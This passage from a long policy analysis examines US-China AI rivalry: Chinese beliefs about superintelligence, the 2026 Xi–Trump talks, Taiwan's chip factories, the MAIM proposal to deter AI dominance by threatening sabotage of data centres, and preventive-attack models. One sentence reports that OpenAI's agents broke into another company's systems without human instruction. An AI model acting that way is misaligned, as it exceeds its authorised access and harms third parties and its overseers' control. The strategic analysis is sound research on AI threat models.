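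These are commercial statements, and they express excitement rather than fear. A company that expects its own models to improve themselves presumably expects to keep up. Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and adds that this could change quickly. The same plans are likely to look more threatening to officials in Washington, who know no more about what happens inside Zhipu than Beijing knows about Anthropic.

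### Three beliefs, unevenly held

Patell and Guest's three conditions help show what is missing. China would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it against China.

The belief in American hostility is easy to document. In a July speech that Chen Zhimin quotes in *Three Paths for China to Lead Global AI Governance* (2026), Xi called on countries to oppose putting one's own security above that of others. Export controls, the cutting off of foreign users and a public dispute over striking Chinese data centres gave Beijing grounds for suspicion. The other two beliefs are much weaker. *Qiushi* has now printed the idea of an intelligence explosion, but as a danger to humanity, and Party theorists like Yang reject the premise. Zhou thinks the American lead is shrinking.

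Suppose an analyst in Beijing is 90% sure of American hostility but gives the other two beliefs only 30% each. If the three are independent, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8%. In the worked example based on Powell's model, the threshold for war is 51%, or 11% for a state that expects hard terms, so 8% is below both. But if a few more articles like Qing Yuan's persuaded the analyst that the chance of a decisive advantage being possible was 50% rather than 30%, the combined probability would rise to 13.5%, above the lower threshold. All these figures are invented, but they show that strong distrust of America need not produce a motive for war, and that a fairly small change of mind about the technology might.

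The fullest statements of the fear attributed to China come from outside China. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a Western analysis, argues that a state that controlled superintelligence would permanently undermine Chinese security, though it concedes that Chinese policy is hard to predict. Chinese strategists read American work closely, so they know the argument. Outsiders don't know whether the people around Xi accept it, and this is the most important open question on the subject.

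### "Leading by a lot"

Trump has done little to calm such fears. On 26 September, two days after Xi's visit to Washington, he told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not slow AI down. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him on cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Trump risks nothing by making such boasts, and Chinese analysts have their own evidence to weigh against them. If Trump believes the United States is far ahead while Beijing believes the gap is closing, China has less reason to attack early. But each side would then expect to do well in a confrontation, and Fearon's account of Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how such overconfidence can leave no bargain that both will accept.

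The two presidents discussed AI three times in 2026. At their meeting in Beijing in May, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Many American experts and legislators hoped for a breakthrough in September but didn't get one. "We didn't spend that much time talking about it," Trump said. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment.

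Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for joint work on AI safety and human control, while Trump opposed global rules. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, describing an agreement that neither country will launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's short record of the meeting adds little. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained by late November how the arrangement would work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.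 The new understanding is much broader but vaguer, and nobody has proposed a way to check it.

The incident channel may be more useful. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without any human telling them to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese utility, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a call from Washington might help. Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, seems to have had such dangers in mind in September, when he urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

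None of this addresses the commitment problem. A rule that people must approve every major attack protects China from a malfunctioning machine, but not from an American president who has gained overwhelming power and decides to use it. The talks also did not slow the competition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

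### Taiwan and its chip factories

China has no good way to stop an AI laboratory in California short of attacking the United States, but it could disrupt the laboratory's supply of chips. American companies design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, though not nearly enough to replace its Taiwanese factories. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. American presidents have usually left it unclear whether they would fight to defend the island.

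A Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough could therefore act against it in a place where its forces are strong and it already claims the right to act. It could start with a blockade, or even slow customs inspections of ships and aircraft, instead of bombing. Either would delay deliveries and leave Washington to decide whether to use force first.

American export controls reduce what China would lose by taking this option. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. The fewer chips China gets from Taiwan, the less it loses if the factories stop. By Powell's reasoning, a smaller loss from war makes a preventive attack more attractive at any given level of fear. Yang admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, so it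 would lose something. It would also lose a great deal of trade and risk a nuclear war.

The controls could have the opposite effect if they keep China so far behind that it has no hope of exploiting the disruption. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmaking is "probably many years behind". But a state that cannot catch up on its own may be more interested in slowing its rival down.

Cutting off Taiwan's chips would slow American AI only gradually, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. If American computing capacity were doubling every year and deliveries stopped completely, the United States would have about 30% less capacity than expected after six months, half the expected capacity after one year, and a quarter after two. If Beijing expected automated research to transform the balance of power within months, a blockade would come too late to prevent it, and American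 companies could respond by moving their remaining chips from customers to research. A blockade makes more sense if China expects a steady American lead to grow for several years. Capturing the factories would help even less, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers and could hardly keep running through an invasion.

An American government that thinks chips will decide the contest has more reason to defend Taiwan, and more reason to read an ordinary Chinese military exercise as the start of a move against Taiwan's chip factories. If it responds by hurrying chips out of Taiwan or sending forces in, Beijing may conclude that its chance to act is disappearing. Each government would then have a reason to move before the other, which would make the crisis unstable.

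No Chinese official is known to have linked the timing of any action against Taiwan to American progress in AI. Beijing's claim to the island is decades older than the technology, and its leaders would judge an invasion mainly by whether it would succeed and how it would affect their rule. AI is more likely to raise the stakes in a crisis that starts over something else, such as a collision at sea or a step towards formal independence. A Chinese leader who did not want to start a war over AI might still keep open the option of attacking TSMC if war broke out for other reasons. President Johnson's advisers likewise kept open the option of attacking China's nuclear sites in 1964 if war broke out for other reasons.

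## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

A blockade of Taiwan would slow American AI only gradually, so a government that wanted faster results might sabotage AI projects directly. In March 2025, the Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which predicted that rival governments would threaten such sabotage and argued that the threat could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" also covers how to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and how the United States can stay competitive, but most of the debate has been about the threats of sabotage.

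The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. The acronym also spells "maim", which is what each state would threaten to do to its rivals' AI projects.

### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state.
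2. Rival governments will see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it before it succeeds.
4. Every government knows this, so none will try for a monopoly.

A lead in AI could threaten rival states' survival whichever weapons it produced. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way round nuclear deterrence. It adds that American promises to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia, which is another example of the commitment problem. If the leading state lost control of its AI, other countries would be in danger too, so even its allies would have reason to object to a reckless project.

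On this view, governments will probably notice the danger because their intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. The leading AI projects are also vulnerable, at least for now, because they have poor security, fragile supply chains, and data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article written to publicise the paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask Americans to imagine that Beijing is in the lead and close to having AI that improves itself. Readers who would want Washington to act then have to expect Beijing to consider acting if the United States were in that position.

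MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and advice about what they should do. A commenter defending the MAIM paper under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* concedes that it could have separated the two more clearly. The advice is that governments should tell one another which projects they would find intolerable and respond in small steps before taking large ones. It also includes building data centres far from cities, opening them to inspection, and not protecting them so heavily that a rival becomes alarmed.

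MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack before its rival has done anything to it, to stop the rival from becoming too strong. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But most such attacks would be preventive in the sense used here, because the rival would be close to gaining a new capability, though not necessarily close to attacking.

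Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, which gave governments time to check an alarming report. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ but think their critics make too much of it. Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They find that AI lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, even if it never learns who was responsible.

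### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot watch one another's AI projects well enough to make MAIM safe. The US government might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and order sabotage. Or it might miss an important new model design and discover too late that China had pulled ahead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief.

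Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms and training methods, which satellite images do not show. DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and the Trump administrations, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Arnold also expects governments to have trouble following many laboratories at once, especially if progress comes in bursts. A state that feared sabotage would have a reason to spread false information to make its projects look less advanced. Spying to see how far a rival has got also looks much the same as spying to steal its work, so monitoring could raise tensions.

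In autumn 2026, Anthropic and METR came to different conclusions about how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which supports Arnold's argument. If Anthropic could be unsure about its own progress, a Chinese intelligence agency could hardly be sure of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that governments will struggle to see one another's progress clearly, but they say this would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, because frightened governments would act on bad information whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. That is a reasonable point about the source of the fear, but governments that followed the proposal would also prepare attacks and make known their willingness to carry them out, so a mistake about a rival's progress could do more harm.

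The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the most advanced AI development altogether, finds the plan for inspections circular. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that governments would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but would need inspections to recognise dangerous projects and so make the threat credible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can start with ordinary spying and add inspections as the methods improve. They describe research on those methods as early but promising.

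*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about detecting a superintelligence project. It expects such a project to need data centres so large that it would be very hard to hide, and to look different from most civilian AI development. It acknowledges that hiding the project would be easier if developers could spread training across many smaller sites. Outsiders would also struggle to distinguish the project from civilian work when the same chips serve customers and do research.

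### Stopping it without a major war

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published in the same month as the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that either country could carry out the threat. In Mazarr's later summary of their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere, and that a determined government could protect the most important computers or distribute them widely.

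Smaller acts of sabotage would be less likely to start a war, but they would achieve less. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In two sets of war games that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. War games are weak evidence because the players invent the effects of weapons that nobody has used, but they make people think through what the victim would do next.

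Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against all these dangers would take a lot of time and effort and make a state much less competitive. They are probably right about the near future, so a capable government could cause delays, which may sometimes be enough. If the leader is six months ahead and both sides are progressing at the same pace, six months of disruption wipes out the lead. But if a tenfold speed-up has already stretched the lead to five years, a six-month stoppage still leaves a lead of four and a half years. Sabotage therefore works best before a dangerous acceleration has begun, which is also when the evidence that one is coming is weakest.

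A second problem is that the threat gives a state little reason to give up its project. Rehman and colleagues observe that the state loses about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the attempt costs 5. A risk-neutral government will go ahead unless sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed. If sabotage succeeds only 60% of the time, the attempt is still worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35, and the rival has to threaten more than 35 in additional harm to deter it.

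MIRI uses a standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a project fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens additional harm. Denial is usually more stable. MIRI expects that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would raise the risk of uncontrolled escalation. It accepts that cautious leaders might give up a project they were quite likely to lose, even if the expected value favoured trying.

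Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. A rival could concentrate its threats on the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research, which would make safer methods more attractive. The determined government would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning, the others would at least learn how determined it was. These benefits are real but more modest than the one originally claimed, that no state would dare to bid for a monopoly.

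### Haste and secrecy

A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block every later attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues therefore think the threat of sabotage would encourage states to hurry. They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with almost paranoid intensity. Arnold describes a spiral much like Schelling's, in which each government suspects that the other will attack it if it seems close to a breakthrough, and so is tempted to attack first.

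According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States could reject MAIM by hardening its projects, concealing their progress, and threatening massive retaliation against any attacker. They consider this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings between the two sides. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if foreign spies can get into a secret project, its rivals can copy the work and keep up, but if they can't, the rivals may decide that only force will stop it. Tight security also tends to concentrate the work in one place, which makes it easier to attack.

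Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage secrecy by treating it as a bad sign. A government that hides and fortifies its AI projects while refusing to negotiate gives its rivals grounds to suspect the worst. But fortifying a project is ambiguous, like speeding up missile launches or enlarging an army, because a company that protects its models against thieves also protects them against saboteurs.

This puts MAIM in conflict with another aim of "Superintelligence Strategy", keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might advise American companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that China could see what they were doing and disrupt it if necessary. If Chinese spies can reach a model, others may be able to as well. According to the comment defending the paper, theft by a rival is not entirely bad,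 because it narrows the gap between the two states and so reduces the need for an attack.

Two of the RAND critics have since recommended making American AI harder to disrupt, which is almost the opposite of deliberate vulnerability. Mazarr would combine this with promises of restraint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If an attack on AI infrastructure would achieve little, nobody has much reason to launch one in a crisis. But a rival that cannot disrupt the leading project has also lost its easiest way to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might then turn to preventive war.

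### Where to draw the line

Even a government with perfect information about a rival's AI would not know when to act, because AI's ability to do research grows a little with each model, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. A state could therefore move towards superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war, which critics call "salami slicing". For example, Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in a little over a year, and it would be hard to say when in that period a rival should have objected.

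Hendrycks has proposed that states treat it as intolerable for a rival to have thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research on the next generation of AI. He and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion", unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave other states time to interfere.

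MIRI thinks this is about the last point at which a rival could react. The step from AI that writes software to AI that automates research is short, and some people think a recursion could move too fast for any response. MIRI would rather restrict advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which come before the dangerous models and are much easier to observe. But restricting them would also hold back many harmless uses of AI and require governments to act against a danger that most of them do not yet believe in.

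Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also work without defining the word. Regular talks could gradually make each side's position clearer, and a small act of sabotage could show a government that it had gone too far.

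The nuclear example can also be used against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney use a similar American statement, from the government's 2018 nuclear review, to argue that China might be too frightened to sabotage American AI. If vague threats have protected the American power grid, they may protect American data centres as well. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, but an anonymous attack is a poor way for one government to tell another what it objects to, because the victim might blame an accident or a third country.

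Any line would also have to satisfy more than two governments. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading AI project, because it cannot compete by building its own. Russia also has little AI of its own to sabotage, so it would have little to fear from retaliation in kind. An understanding between Washington and Beijing about acceptable research would not bind Moscow, and an American victim of sabotage might not be able to tell whether China or Russia was responsible.

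MAIM's critics and defenders also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the state seeking total dominance much better, and that disrupting its project would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments recognise the danger, and note that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But at present nearly everyone regards training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an act of war. An American company trying to beat its competitors would probably not realise that others saw its project as a bid for world domination until it was attacked.

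### The odds of it working

Delaney restates MAIM as three predictions and puts a probability on each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three, he estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will hold back American AI as predicted.

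The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China will carry out serious sabotage and the United States will not back down, the outcome in which a wider war would be most likely. By Delaney's estimates, if China acts, there is a 40% chance that the United States will refuse to yield. He suggests that American politicians might think it weak to give in, or might take China's warnings for a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. But China might offer to limit its own AI at the same time, which would make it easier for an American president to agree.

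The 70% is the most doubtful of the three numbers. Delaney says it reflects how much he expects China's awareness of AI to grow in the coming years. Most of what Chinese officials and experts have published points to a much lower figure today, and Mazarr likewise finds little sign that they expect a sudden strategic defeat. He thinks they have good reason not to, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and many of its benefits to take years to become usable power. If Delaney's first figure were 30%, the chance that MAIM would work as predicted would fall to 11%, and the chance that sabotage would occur and the United States would defy it would fall to 7%.

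Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the advice. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a long joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. Which risks are worth taking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

### The Manhattan Trap

Three months before "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used much the same reasoning about rivals in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue against a US crash programme to build superintelligence before China can. The case for such a programme assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they point out that if both are true, China and Russia also have reason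 to regard the American programme as a threat to their survival. Those countries might then risk a limited attack to stop it, hoping that the war would stay limited too.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions but find little comfort in any of them. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, so the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might be able to deceive rivals about its progress, but deception is unlikely to work on such a large project. Finally, rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but they would then have to be very close behind, which would leave the United States no time to be careful.

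This argument is persuasive if governments are certain, but they are usually unsure, and a state needs less confidence to justify racing than attacking. Suppose that losing its independence would do a state 100 units of harm, and that it puts the chance of a rival's AI causing this at p. Joining the race does the state 5 units of harm and removes a quarter of the danger, so it is worthwhile when 25p is greater than 5, or p is above 20%. Attacking does 40 units of harm, mainly because of the risk of war, and removes three-quarters of the danger. It is better than racing only when 75p − 40 is greater than 25p − 5, or p is above 70%. If p is between 20% and 70%, the state races and does not attack.

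The inference in *The Manhattan Trap* therefore fails across a wide range of beliefs, and most governments' beliefs probably fall within or below that range today. But the range shrinks if sabotage does less harm to the state that carries it out. If a covert operation set that state back by 15 and halved the danger, it would be better than racing once p was above 40%. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely. They also cite a war game in which the states that had fallen behind in AI regularly ended up fighting the leader.

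Rival governments may also hold different beliefs about AI. Washington might race because it feared China, while Beijing still doubted that superintelligence was possible. This weakens the claim that a race is pointless if the rival is unaware of the stakes, because the United States might reasonably want a head start in case China recognised them later. But an American crash programme might itself alert China. If Beijing took the spending as evidence that Washington knew something it did not, its estimate of the danger could rise from the level at which it would race to the level at which it would attack.

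Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back together. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine, so even poor inspections might provide enough assurance.

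That conclusion depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 to being the only state to hold back. Katzke and Futerman say elsewhere that a state regards being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome, which suggests a value well below that of a race. If the value is −20, a state needs to be at least 72% sure the other will hold back.

The threat of sabotage could reduce how confident a state must be that its rival will keep an agreement. Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need much enforcement, but Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would not accept one without some way to stop a cheater. If a state that kept its word had a 75% chance of disabling a cheater's project, and success merely returned both countries to an ordinary race, it would need to be only about 38% sure of the other's restraint. MAIM therefore looks more useful for enforcing an agreement than for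 replacing one, though the calculation assumes that the sabotage does not start a war.

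## Whether a government would attack first

A threat to sabotage AI projects can deter a rival only if the rival thinks some government would carry it out. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine how likely a government is to attack. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and consider two motives for war, securing AGI's advantages for oneself and denying them to a rival. They find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The debate over MAIM was mostly about prevention, with a worried China sabotaging the leading American projects. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger is greater after one country has built AGI.

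### What leaders would weigh

RAND, which published the study, also uses the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in its framework:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available kinds of preventive attack would work
- how much those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

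A government is most likely to attack first if its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark concludes that the danger depends largely on whether leaders take AGI seriously. Advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI might become could therefore make an attack more likely.

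The belief that a lead will last is probably the weakest of these. A collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives several reasons to doubt it (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They add that nobody would know how large a temporary lead was or how long it would last, which gives the leader less reason to do anything drastic with it. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, China would not want to destroy the American laboratories.

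According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

Whether an attack would work depends on the target. Mueller's list of targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. A defender has to protect all of these because the attacker can pick the weakest, using missiles, malicious software, saboteurs or assassins. But hitting one target is much easier than stopping the whole American industry, which is large and has a lot of spare capacity. The RAND study recommends adding more spare capacity by spreading data centres out and strengthening them, so that progress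 does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

AI differs most from older targets in what an attack requires. Bombing a country's reactors takes an air force, but a cyberattack on a laboratory may take only a small team. Mueller points out that if the downside of an attack is small enough, even a very small chance of success can justify it. The attacker may also hope to stay anonymous, which makes a threat of retaliation less frightening. Retaliation against its own AI projects would do little to deter a state already losing the race, so the consequences that matter are those outside AI, above all the risk that a limited attack leads to a war between nuclear powers.

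The last variable covers more than the expectation of war. Leaders may also think conflict is inevitable because they expect a stronger rival to make excessive demands, which is the fear that Fearon described in 1995. American and Chinese officials have plenty of grounds for such suspicion. Mueller warns against assuming that it will last, since both countries will have new leaders before long, probably before anyone has AGI. (He does not expect AGI before the 2030s.)

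A rough rule combines the variables. Let p be the probability that the shift in power will happen, q the probability that the rival would exploit it, s the probability that an attack would prevent it, L the harm the shift would do to the state considering an attack, and c the harm that state expects to suffer from attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if p × q × s × L is greater than c. Suppose that a state is behind in AI and that losing its independence would do it 100 units of harm. If it puts p at 50%, q at 90% and s at 30%, an attack would prevent 13.5 units of expected harm. The state would therefore not attempt a covert operation that it expects to do it 20 units of harm, or an open strike that it expects to do it 40.

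### Attacking to keep a monopoly

A state that already had AGI would no longer have to guess whether the technology was possible or how useful it was. It might have new tools for finding and disabling a rival's project, which would raise the chance of success and perhaps lower the cost. But it would have less to lose, because a country that gives up a monopoly usually keeps its independence. If it puts p at 90%, q at 80% and s at 70%, and values the monopoly at 60, an attack is worth about 30. That justifies the covert operation at 20 but not the open strike at 40. This is roughly the pattern Burdette and Demelash describe, with a low risk of war overall and a higher risk from the side that is ahead.

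The figures are invented, but some historical cases are consistent with them. Germany had the strongest army in Europe when Moltke argued for attacking Russia, and the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when Kennedy's officials discussed bombing a Chinese nuclear programme that had not yet produced a warhead. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared they were falling behind and did not attack.

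A state with a decisive advantage does not always attack first. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A monopoly on AGI might be easier to enforce, since in 1949 the United States had few atomic bombs and they were hard to deliver. But force might also be less necessary, because a country whose AI was improving much faster than anyone else's could stay ahead without it, unless a rival was catching up by theft.

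### If the explosion were visible

Rendall and colleagues focus on the state that is behind, and begin with reasons to doubt that it would attack. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's programme might not be feasible, because cyberattacks might fail and the data centres are in China and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks as harmless as training software.

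Rendall and colleagues say, however, that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, much as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. In the rough rule above, such evidence would raise p. If the state that is behind became 95% sure instead of 50%, an attack would be worth about 26 to it instead of 13.5. That would make the covert operation worthwhile, but not the open strike.

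The condition is hard to meet, because an intelligence explosion may not be evident from outside while there is still time to act. Anthropic needed months to decide that its own research had reached its threshold, and a foreign government would have less evidence. The Cuban precedent is also less alarming than it sounds. Kennedy had American spy-plane photographs of the missiles that he could show to the world, and he still chose a naval blockade and a bargain over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted.

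Politicians' disbelief about advanced AI may be a weaker safeguard against preventive war than it was when few of them had thought about the subject. The American government now calls the technology "super intelligence", and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has printed the phrase "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues argue that disbelief makes preventive war less likely but also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

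### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

So far the main obstacle to an attack has been the danger of retaliation by a nuclear power. If AI could remove that danger, the other variables would matter much more. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who worry that AI might locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. A government that expected a rival to gain either ability would have reason to act first.

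Fearon, whose work on the causes of war explains why a declining state might attack, thinks this is very unlikely. In his essay for the RAND volume, he argues that the essential effect of nuclear weapons is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces and economy relative to those of other countries. North Korea now has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Growth in a rival's economy, even if very large, would not change that. To remove that security, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

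A disarming strike has to destroy or disable every weapon that could reach the attacker's cities. Suppose a country has 100 submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, the attacker knows exactly where each one is, and each attack has a 99% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 attacks succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising the success rate to 99.9% raises that chance to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. So even knowing every target's location would not be enough, and the attacker would not know them all for long because submarines and launchers move. If the defender also built nine convincing decoys for each real launcher, the attacker would need ten times as many weapons to have the same odds against the launchers.

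Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that some of the underlying problems may be impossible for any computer to solve. To find hidden launchers, an attacker has to combine readings from many kinds of sensor, and the number of possible interpretations grows too fast for even an extremely powerful machine to sort through. Fearon adds that AI also can't predict plans that depend on chance. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to attack, no AI can know the result until the order goes out.

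His best argument is that nobody could test such a strike. People can improve an air traffic system after small failures, but an attack on a whole nuclear arsenal happens once, and thousands of steps all have to go right. An AI could run simulations and report a 99% chance of success, but leaders would have no good way to check that figure and would be risking their cities if they relied on it. This limits what they would dare to do even if the AI was right.

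Disabling the enemy's communications would not solve the problem either, because the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. Fearon expects a threatened state to separate its nuclear command systems from other networks much more strictly, and he thinks good encryption and printed code tables could protect the messages that must travel by radio.

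Perfect missile defence looks even harder. An opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon attributes this partly to its worries about American missile defences. He also reports a suggestion that, if better sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

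Some of these countermeasures are frightening. If nuclear powers hid bombs in each other's cities, they would have second-strike capability but very little crisis stability. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers as well as expense.

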